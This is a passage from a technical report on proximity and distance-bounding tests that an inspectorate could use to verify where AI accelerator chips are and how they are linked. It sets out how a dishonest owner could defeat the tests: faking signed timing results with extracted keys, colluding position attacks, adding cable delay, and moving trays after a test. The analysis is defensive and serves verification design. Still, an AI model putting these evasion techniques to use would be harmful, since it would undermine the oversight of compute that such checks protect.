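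An honest exchange took 24.4 milliseconds on average under Mastercard's protocol, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Under PayBCR it took 40.8 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 4.3, because the calls to the TPM were slow and their speed varied. The researchers concluded that both protocols can stop relays that add 10 milliseconds or more, but not those that add less than 5.

The table is based on an assumed time limit halfway between the average honest time and the average relayed time. It gives the share of honest payments that this limit would reject, which is also the share of relayed payments it would accept. The calculation assumes that the times follow a bell curve.

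| Delay added by the relay | Mastercard's protocol | PayBCR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 41% | 45% |
| 5 milliseconds | 12% | 28% |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.9% | 12% |
| 20 milliseconds | Below 0.001% | 1% |
| 36 milliseconds | Below 0.001% | 0.001% |

On these figures, PayBCR's 10-millisecond threshold is generous. Earlier relays built from ordinary phones added 36 to 100 milliseconds, so PayBCR would detect nearly all of them. It would not detect specialist equipment like that used by car thieves, which can relay a signal in a few microseconds.

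Light can travel 1,500 kilometres and back in 10 milliseconds. TPMs count time in milliseconds, so two accelerators could use signed timestamps as PayBCR does, but they would need a finer clock. They would have an advantage over the card reader because a single chip could contain the timer, the signing key and the circuit that sends the challenge, leaving no untrusted reader between the clock and the wire.

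### Checking the order of events instead of the time

Software that proves protocols secure generally can't handle distances and arrival times. In 2018 Sjouke Mauw and colleagues showed that checking the order of events is enough for protocols with an honest reader. Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues extended this result to dishonest readers, to cards and readers that move during the test, and to protocols where one party records the times and another checks them.

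Their condition requires that whenever the bank concludes that a card was near a TPM, someone compared the TPM's two timestamps and the card did something between them. They proved that a protocol meets this condition if and only if it is secure in their full model, which includes time and distance.

Suppose first that the card did nothing between the two timestamps. An attacker could then repeat the exchange with the card a thousand kilometres away and all the other parties in one room, and make the timestamps as close together as he liked.

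If the card must always act between the two timestamps, its action must remain even when every event outside a chain of cause and effect from the first timestamp to the second is removed. The chain therefore runs from the TPM to the card and back. No message travels faster than light, so t₂ − t₁ is at least the time light needs for the round trip.

A program called ProVerif checked the condition for PayBCR in less than a second, for any number of banks, cards and TPMs. The researchers also examined PayCCR, a related protocol in which the card checks the timestamps. They first had to modify it, because the bank never received the timestamps. Even in the modified version, they found that a bank might accept a payment in which a dishonest card had acted as a TPM. Two accelerators of the same model would be even easier to confuse, so each signed message should state whether its signer was measuring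 or answering.

The proof's model treats processing as instantaneous and random numbers as impossible to guess, so the designer still has to calculate the timing slack and the odds of guessing single bits. The proof also offers no protection if the TPM or the card is dishonest, because in either case any protocol automatically counts as secure under the researchers' definition.

In *Provable-Security Model for Strong Proximity-based Attacks*, Boureanu, Chen and Ivey (2020) turned the idea behind PayBCR into a general design called validated distance bounding, in which one party measures the round-trip time and another rechecks it. In one version, the party that rechecks the time is an outsider, like the inspectorate. Boureanu et al. believe their formal model of distance bounding is the first in which the party that measures the time can be dishonest. But the model still gives that party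 a tamper-resistant component that the attacker can't corrupt. How well the design would work for the inspectorate therefore depends heavily on which parts of the two accelerators the owner has corrupted.

### Both chips intact

Suppose both accelerators have their original circuits and firmware, and their keys have never leaked. The owner controls everything else, including the wire between them, the board's clocks and the cooling. The owner can't forge a signed time, so the distance limit holds, apart from the slack created by tampering with the parts the owner controls.

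Let L be the length of the declared trace, v the signal's speed along it, p the processing delay and s the slack left after calibration. The owner replaces the trace with a path at the speed of light, cuts the processing delay by a fraction a, and makes the measuring chip's timer run slow by a fraction ε. The greatest distance at which the chips can still pass is

d = (c / 2) × [(2L/v + p + s) / (1 − ε) − (1 − a) × p]

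The table applies this to a 5-centimetre trace, with processing 10% faster and the timer 5% slow. It uses the earlier delay estimates for the three places where the test could run.

| Where the test runs | Processing delay | Slack after calibration | Greatest separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, over a direct link | 1,010 ns | 20 ns | 26 m |
| Link controller | 100 ns | 5 ns | 3.2 m |
| Signalling circuit | 1 ns | 0.1 ns | 15 cm |

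If the test runs in the signalling circuit, an owner who combined every trick could place the chips at most 15 centimetres apart. If it runs in software, the same tricks would let the owner move one chip to another row of racks.

### One chip compromised

If the owner has compromised only the answering chip, the signed times can still be trusted. The distance limit holds if a fixed circuit protects the key and the reply tables, but an owner who has extracted the key can have a nearby impostor answer in the chip's place.

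Compromising the measuring chip is more useful to the owner, because that chip can then sign any reply time the owner chooses. An honest answering chip's signature doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover how long the replies took.

Testing in both directions helps if at least one chip is honest, because that chip will report the time it actually measured. Each chip times the other and signs its own result, and the inspectorate accepts the pair only if both results are good.

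| What the owner has compromised | Test in one direction | Test in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering chip's firmware, but not its guarded key and tables | Limit holds | Limit holds |
| Measuring chip's firmware, but not its guarded key and tables | No limit | Limit holds |
| Answering chip's key | Limit applies to any device with that key | Limit applies to any device with that key |
| Measuring chip's key | No limit | Limit applies to any device with that key |

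Even with two-way testing, an owner who steals a single key can move the chips apart and still pass the test. But the inspectorate no longer has to know which chip to distrust, and an owner who can only change firmware gains nothing by doing so.

An owner who can compromise one accelerator can often compromise the other, because chips of the same model share the same firmware flaws. If the owner instead extracts keys with laboratory tools, they have to repeat the work on every chip and may destroy some of them.

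### Both chips compromised

Once the owner has both keys, there is no need to run the test. An ordinary computer can produce the whole result:

1. The inspectorate sends a fresh random number to show that the result is new.
2. The computer picks a nonce for each chip and calculates the two reply tables.
3. It picks 155 random challenges and looks up the correct replies.
4. It makes up 155 round-trip times, with the same average and spread as those of an honest pair.
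5. It signs everything with both chips' keys, including the inspectorate's random number, and sends it off.

Even if the signatures are valid, the replies match the challenges and every measured time is within the limit, the two accelerators may be on different continents or switched off.

Cryptographers call this a simulation argument. The fake results follow exactly the same probability distribution as honest ones, so any rule that accepts 99% of honest results also accepts 99% of fakes:

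P(accept a fake result) = P(accept an honest result)

This attack does not depend on the details of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. The computer could simulate more rounds, longer keys, extra signatures or two-way testing just as easily, because whoever holds the key can sign a message reporting any round-trip time.

The owner may not need to extract the keys. If the chips' timing circuits and firmware will sign anything, the computer can prepare the result and send each chip its part to sign.

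A deadline for the whole result would not help. The timed phase of an honest test takes about 16 microseconds, while the delay between the data centre and the inspectorate can vary by milliseconds. The computer also skips the timed phase, so it could finish early and wait. A separate physical fingerprint would not help either, because the computer could request one from the real chip, wherever that chip is.

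### Clocks outside the building

The owner can't invent a time that the inspectorate measures with its own clock. The inspectorate might therefore place several trusted stations around the data centre, have each send a challenge, and time the replies. Researchers call this position verification.

Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved in 2009 that no such protocol is secure against several cheats working together if location is all that distinguishes an honest device from a dishonest one. According to *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), their result holds even if the cheats have limited computing power.

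The attack is easiest to see on a line. Two stations stand 100 metres apart, and a device claims to be at the midpoint. Each station sends a challenge, timed so that the two arrive at the midpoint together, and the correct reply depends on both. The owner puts one device 20 metres to the left of the midpoint and another 20 metres to the right. With time zero as the moment when the challenges meet at the midpoint, the left-hand device works as follows:

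| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −67 ns | The left station's challenge arrives. The device keeps a copy and lets the challenge travel on. |
| +67 ns | The right station's challenge arrives. The device works out the reply and sends it to the left station. |
| +167 ns | The reply reaches the left station, 30 metres away. |

An honest device at the midpoint would reply at time zero, and its reply would also reach the left station, 50 metres away, at +167 nanoseconds. The right-hand device matches this timing at the right station, so neither station can detect that the midpoint is empty.

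The attack requires both devices to hold all the information that the honest device holds. If the correct reply depended on a key that existed in only one chip, two devices in different places couldn't both calculate it. But an owner who has extracted the keys can load them onto as many devices as necessary.

*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* calculates that the cheats must still be inside an oval region that includes both stations and is longer than the distance between them. Stations on either side of a data centre could therefore show that devices with the right keys were in or near the building, but not that they were on the same board.

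Chandran and colleagues found an exception for cheats who can store only part of what they receive. Assuming that a data centre's owner has this limit would be unwise.

### What quantum signals change

*The Garden-Hose Game* (Buhrman, Fehr and colleagues, 2011) points out that the 2009 attack works because each device can keep a copy of a challenge and also share it. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so a protocol that uses quantum signals can interfere with the copying.

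*Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experimental test of one such protocol. The device under test creates two entangled photons, whose measurement results are linked, then keeps one and sends the other to a verifier. Two verifiers then send random challenges that arrive at the claimed position at the same time, and together the challenges determine how the device must measure its photon. The device sends the result to both verifiers, which compare it with the measurement of the other photon. Two cheats, one on each side of the claimed position, can still copy the challenges, but they can't both hold the photon.

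The test ran for about 260,000 rounds, and collecting the data took just under 22 minutes. It placed the device within 58.1 metres of one verifier and 64.6 metres of the other. The researchers set the chance of accepting a cheat at no more than 1%, but only for an attacker who uses the same strategy separately in every round.

A team including researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a similar experiment with verifiers 195 metres apart (NIST, 2026). It located a device along a line 2.47 times more precisely than the best classical protocol could, and the chance of accepting a cheat was at most 2⁻⁶⁴. In this version, nobody has to trust the quantum equipment, but the verifiers still have to trust their own clocks.

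Neither method is secure against every attacker. Cheats who share enough entangled particles beforehand can break any quantum protocol of this kind, although *Quantum Cryptography Beyond Quantum Key Distribution* (2015) notes that the number of particles needed for the known general attack grows exponentially with the length of the messages. The NIST team's experiment was secure only against attackers with very little shared entanglement, but the team proved that longer challenges would protect against attackers with more.

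For two accelerators, the bigger difficulties are scale and identity. The smaller of the two radii that Kon and colleagues measured is about 580 times a 10-centimetre limit. Even a perfect test would show only that something at the claimed spot had measured a photon correctly. The owner could put a suitable quantum device there, with copies of any keys it needed, and keep the accelerator somewhere else.

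### A timing device that belongs to the inspectorate

The inspectorate could instead put its own small timing device on the board, much as ProximiTEE uses a trusted USB device. The device would sit on the link between the accelerators and test each one. If the tests show that each accelerator is within 5 centimetres of the device, the two are at most 10 centimetres apart.

The inspectorate then no longer has to trust either accelerator's clock or the time it reports. It still has to trust that both accelerators' keys are secret, because an owner who has extracted them can use them in two small pieces of hardware placed beside the device. It also has to trust the device, which stays in the owner's building and so would need its own oscillator and some protection against being opened.

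The choice of link could make impostors harder to use. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock" design in which all data entering or leaving an accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. If the timing device were part of that processor, an impostor beside it would have to answer a few hundred timed bits and also pass the accelerator's working data to the real chip and back at the full speed of the link. An owner might manage that with a good cable, but probably not with a tiny hidden device and an ordinary network connection.

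The owner would also have to trust the inspectorate's device not to spy on its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest installing processors from several manufacturers, giving them all the same instructions and checking that their outputs agree. Either approach could reassure both sides about a timing device.

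### Sealing the chips and the link together

A tamper-responding enclosure erases the keys or disables the hardware when its sensors detect an attempt to open it. Petrie and Aarne say the enclosure could surround a single chip, a board, a tray or a whole rack. A proximity proof is better protected if one enclosure contains both accelerators, the link between them and the clocks, because the owner can't reach any of these without setting off the sensors. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, the link is outside, and the owner can still relay messages or change the wire.

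If both chips are sealed in one enclosure, the distance between them hardly needs measuring, because whoever sealed the enclosure set that distance. Each chip can show that it is still inside by signing with a key that the enclosure would erase if opened. A timing test would then be a backup in case someone got past the tamper sensors.

Payment terminals already erase their keys when someone opens them. Drimer and Murdoch think this doesn't help customers, because the erasure leaves no visible sign and a criminal can build a fake terminal anyway. But if an AI chip did the same, a remote verifier would notice that the chip could no longer sign.

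It is uncertain how well such enclosures would withstand a determined owner. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates the physical security of cryptographic devices, and Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Little is publicly known about how the four work, and it is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state. An enclosure for accelerators would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do.

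One alternative is to derive the key from the enclosure's physical properties, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery. But Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a fast attack might succeed before the system detected it.

The inspectorate must also trust whoever closes the enclosure. A manufacturer could close it at the factory, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protections would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Existing accelerators could get enclosures sooner, but someone the inspectorate trusts would have to check each pair of chips before sealing it in.

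### Opening a sample of the boards

An inspector looking at a board can see how far apart the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that inspections could begin immediately, unlike new on-chip mechanisms.

They would not need to open every board. If the owner has altered a fraction f of the boards and the inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered board is

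P(caught) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the owner of a large data centre has altered 10% of its boards, 29 inspections give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the owner has altered only 1%, the same chance requires 299 inspections.

Sampling therefore works best against an owner who has to cheat on a large scale, for example to join many small pods into one training cluster. It is much weaker when cheating on a single pair of chips matters, because inspectors would have to open 9,500 of 10,000 boards to have a 95% chance of finding the one that was altered.

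Tamper-evident seals, which show signs of opening but do not erase anything, could make each inspection quicker. They are cheaper than tamper-responding enclosures and need no battery. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

The inspectors also need to check that the accelerators in front of them are the ones that signed the results. They could bring a timing device, connect it directly to each chip's pins and ask the chip to sign a fresh random number. That would expose non-working replicas like those in the Super Micro indictment, but not a working chip loaded with another chip's key. To find one of those, they would have to send some of the chips to a laboratory.

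## What does a passed test show, and for how long?

The timed phase of a 155-round test lasts about 16 microseconds. A pass shows that the answering chip, or something holding its key, was nearby during that time, but not where the chip was a minute later.

A failed test shows even less, because anyone with access to the wire can delay a signal. A slow reply may come from a distant chip, a busy chip, or a nearby chip whose owner has added a coil of cable. If no reply comes, the wire may have broken or the owner may have unplugged it. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

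Zheng, Safavi-Naini and Ahmadi (2014), in *Distance Lower Bounding*, studied the opposite problem, in which a device must prove that it is farther away than some limit. For example, a company might allow unrestricted internet access only to employees outside its main offices. They proved that secure proofs of this kind are impossible without physical assumptions about the device or the channel. A device under its holder's full control can delay its correct reply to appear farther away. Even if the device is honest, someone else can block its messages and pass them on later.

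*Secure Distance Bounding* (Zheng, 2015) describes a partial remedy for delayed replies from devices with limited memory. The verifier follows each challenge with enough data to overwrite any program that might be holding back the reply, so the program can delay the reply only until the data has arrived. This would not help much with accelerators. A B200 has 178 gibibytes of memory, which would take about 0.2 seconds to fill at 900 gigabytes per second. By delaying its reply that long, a nearby chip could make itself seem 32,000 kilometres away. The remedy also assumes that the device's holder can't alter the hardware, but an accelerator's owner might.

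### Requiring chips to be together or apart

A timing test suits a rule that requires chips to be close together, such as one that keeps a guarantee processor beside its accelerator. A quick reply is evidence of compliance, and an owner who wants to pass gains nothing by adding delay.

Suppose a rule forbids fast links among more than four accelerators, and an owner has secretly linked eight. The inspectorate asks for a test between chips 1 and 5. If the test has its own wire, the owner can disconnect it. If it runs over the data link, the owner can add 10 metres of cable, which lengthens the round trip by about 100 nanoseconds and makes the chips seem up to 15 metres farther apart. The extra delay is only about 6% of the 1,610-nanosecond round trip between two B300s, so it would probably have little effect on training.

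Distance is also the wrong thing to measure for this rule. Two accelerators can share a fast data link from opposite ends of a rack, or have none despite sitting side by side. Even if all four declared chips pass, there may be a fifth that was not declared.

The evidence for this kind of rule has to come from the links. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves an accelerator and issuing keys only for the permitted connections. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its PCI Express traffic, but encrypting NVLink traffic would probably need more of these circuits. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, encrypts data on every internal connection, including NVLink.

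An owner might still send training data through the servers' ordinary processors instead of directly between accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be slower and suggest that adding delay to those connections could discourage it further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if inspections confirm that a data centre's links are slow, the owner could also use this as evidence that it isn't running especially large models for users.

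### What can change after the test

An owner can separate chips after they pass the test, even when a rule requires them to be together. According to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, swapping a compute tray in that rack takes about five minutes. An owner could put two trays in neighbouring slots for the test and then move one to another hall.

The owner can also leave the chips where they are and send the data by another route. The most precise version of the test uses a short wire separate from the data links. A guarantee processor could pass every test on that wire while its accelerator sent data through a connection the processor didn't monitor.

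Timing the data link itself would help, but a test run at the link controller would allow about 75 centimetres of extra distance, compared with 1.5 centimetres on a dedicated circuit. The chips could instead encrypt the data link with a key from the same session as the test. The inspectorate would then know that the same two chips were at the ends of both the timed connection and the data link, but the data cable could still be any length.

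### Repeating the test

ProximiTEE, which tests an Intel enclave from a trusted USB device, keeps timing replies after the first test to detect later moves. Puddu set it to send a challenge every 12 milliseconds. The device keeps a sliding window of the most recent reply times and compares them with two thresholds, 186 and 205 microseconds.

| Reply times in the window | What the device does |
|---|---|
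| Enough are within 186 microseconds, and none reach 205 | Keeps the connection open |
| One is 205 microseconds or more | Stops passing data to the enclave until the window is acceptable again |
| Two or more are 205 microseconds or more | Ends the session and revokes the computer's approval |

The second threshold lets the device tolerate moderately slow replies, which honest computers sometimes produce. The checks use about 156 kilobytes per second, which is roughly 0.025% of the USB link's capacity. (The thesis prints a figure ten times smaller.)

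Puddu estimates that the probability of wrongly ending an honest session is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ over ten years, with about two minutes of downtime from false alarms. This looks too optimistic, because the probability seems to apply to one pair of replies rather than to ten years of them. He gets it by squaring the chance that a single honest reply takes 205 microseconds or more, so that chance must be about 1.3%. At 83 replies a second, an honest computer would produce a reply that slow about once a second, and two in a row about every 75 seconds.

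Ending the session only after eight slow replies in a row could fix this. If slow replies are independent, the ten-year probability would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the device would still react to a relay in about a tenth of a second. But slow replies may come in bursts. The time to compute a reply rose from the normal 6–10 microseconds to as much as 20 when all eight of a computer's processor cores were busy.

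The bigger limitation for accelerators is that Puddu considers only well-meaning users who might unplug the device. He excludes anyone who connects it to several computers with custom wiring, or who quickly and repeatedly moves it between two. An accelerator's owner could do either. For example, the owner could use a fast switch to connect one guarantee processor to two accelerators in turn, so that the processor passed both tests while monitoring only one of the accelerators. The inspectorate would have to check that no guarantee processor appeared in the results for more than one accelerator.

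### A schedule for many chips

A group of N chips contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 nodes with four GPUs each, and NVIDIA says the same generation of NVLink can connect up to 576 GPUs. The table shows how long each chip would be busy if every pair in a group ran the test in both directions.

The dedicated circuit needs 155 rounds of 100 nanoseconds, and the software test needs about 20,000 rounds of 1,610 nanoseconds. Each chip tests one partner at a time, while other pairs run their own tests.

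| Group | Pairs | Tests, both directions | Time per chip, dedicated circuit | Time per chip, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node of 4 | 6 | 12 | 93 microseconds | 0.2 seconds |
| One rack of 72 | 2,556 | 5,112 | 2.2 milliseconds | 4.6 seconds |
| 576 linked GPUs | 165,600 | 331,200 | 18 milliseconds | 37 seconds |

A ten-centimetre limit makes sense only for chips in the same node. Across a whole rack, the software test could at best confirm that the chips were within a few metres of each other. Other traffic would slow the replies, so it would have to pause during this test.

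Radio devices can avoid testing every pair. *GDB* (Capkun, El Defrawy and Tsudik, 2010) describes a group protocol in which every device hears every message, and each device's reply also serves as the challenge to the next. For 72 devices and 155 rounds, this reduces timed messages from about 1.6 million to 22,320. Because all the devices hear the same reply, a dishonest device can't delay it for only one partner. But if chips are connected by separate wires, the other chips can't overhear an exchange, and the owner can lengthen one wire without changing the rest.

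The inspectorate could reduce the work by testing every chip against one central chip, which requires testing only 71 pairs per rack and still limits how far apart any two chips can be. But if the owner compromised the central chip and one other, the limit on the distance between those two would no longer hold.

Swapping a tray takes about five minutes, so a check every minute would leave too little time to move one between checks. The inspectorate would have to treat a missed check as a failure, because otherwise the owner could turn off the test during a move. The table gives the expected number of false alarms per year if one honest test in a million fails, which on the dedicated circuit means about one wrong bit in 300 million.

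| Schedule | Share of each chip's time | Tests per year | Alarms after one failure | Alarms after two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack, pairs within nodes, every minute, dedicated circuit | 0.00016% | 114 million | 114 | 0.0001 |
| One rack, every pair, every hour, software | 0.13% | 45 million | 45 | 0.00004 |
| 100,000 accelerators, pairs within nodes, every minute, dedicated circuit | 0.00016% | 158 billion | 158,000 | 0.16 |

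If each test allowed only one attempt, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have more than 400 false alarms a day. Repeating a failed test immediately almost eliminates them if the failures are independent. The repeat barely weakens security, because it only doubles a cheat's one-in-2⁶⁴ chance of passing.

### Faults and repairs

A broken cable will fail the second test too. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a report from Alibaba that 0.057% of the links between its servers and network switches fail each month. If the 150,000 timed wires in a data centre of 100,000 accelerators failed at that rate, about 1,000 would break each year. Short traces on a circuit board should be more reliable than network cables, so the true number may be much lower.

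The software test depends on the data cables instead. An NVL72 rack has 5,184 copper cables, according to LightCounting. At Alibaba's failure rate, about three of them would fail each month.

Other faults would also interrupt the checks. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that NVLink errors were the most common fault in a 504-GPU cluster, with five cases (29.4% of the total). *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if the average network link lasted five years, a training job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. It also reports that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. If similar slowdowns affected the links that the software test uses, an honest pair could keep failing for over an hour.

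After a fault, an honest operator would have to explain which pairs stopped passing, when they stopped and why. A damaged cable might affect one pair, while a failed switch could affect many at once. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), most NVLink faults came from failed switches, which the system reported with a specific error code. A matching code in the log would support the operator's account, but the owner could forge an unsigned log.

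There may not always be a useful log entry. The same report describes network card failures that looked like stalled jobs because a bug in Nvidia's communication software kept the errors from being reported. The operator might then need time to find the cause before explaining it.

After a repair, a new cable may be longer or carry signals at a different speed, so the operator would have to document the part and run a new test. A replacement accelerator has a different identity and changes the calibrated delay of every pair it belongs to. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 22.9% of interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs to GPU memory and 7.4% to faulty GPU computation. Some of these faults would probably require a new accelerator.

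A dishonest owner could invent faults to explain why chips stopped passing. If a data centre normally had about 1,000 broken wires a year, the number could easily vary by 30 through chance, so 30 invented faults would be hard to notice.

The inspectorate could make false reports less useful by requiring the chips to withhold the data link's encryption key until they passed the test again. This resembles ProximiTEE's rule of stopping traffic after a slow reply. But it would penalise honest operators, because a broken timing wire would shut down a working data link.

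O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips in an approved group as an open research question. Someone would have to authorise the new chip without giving the owner a way to add extra ones. The inspectorate would also want to know what happened to the old chip, because a chip the operator reported as broken might still be working in another rack.
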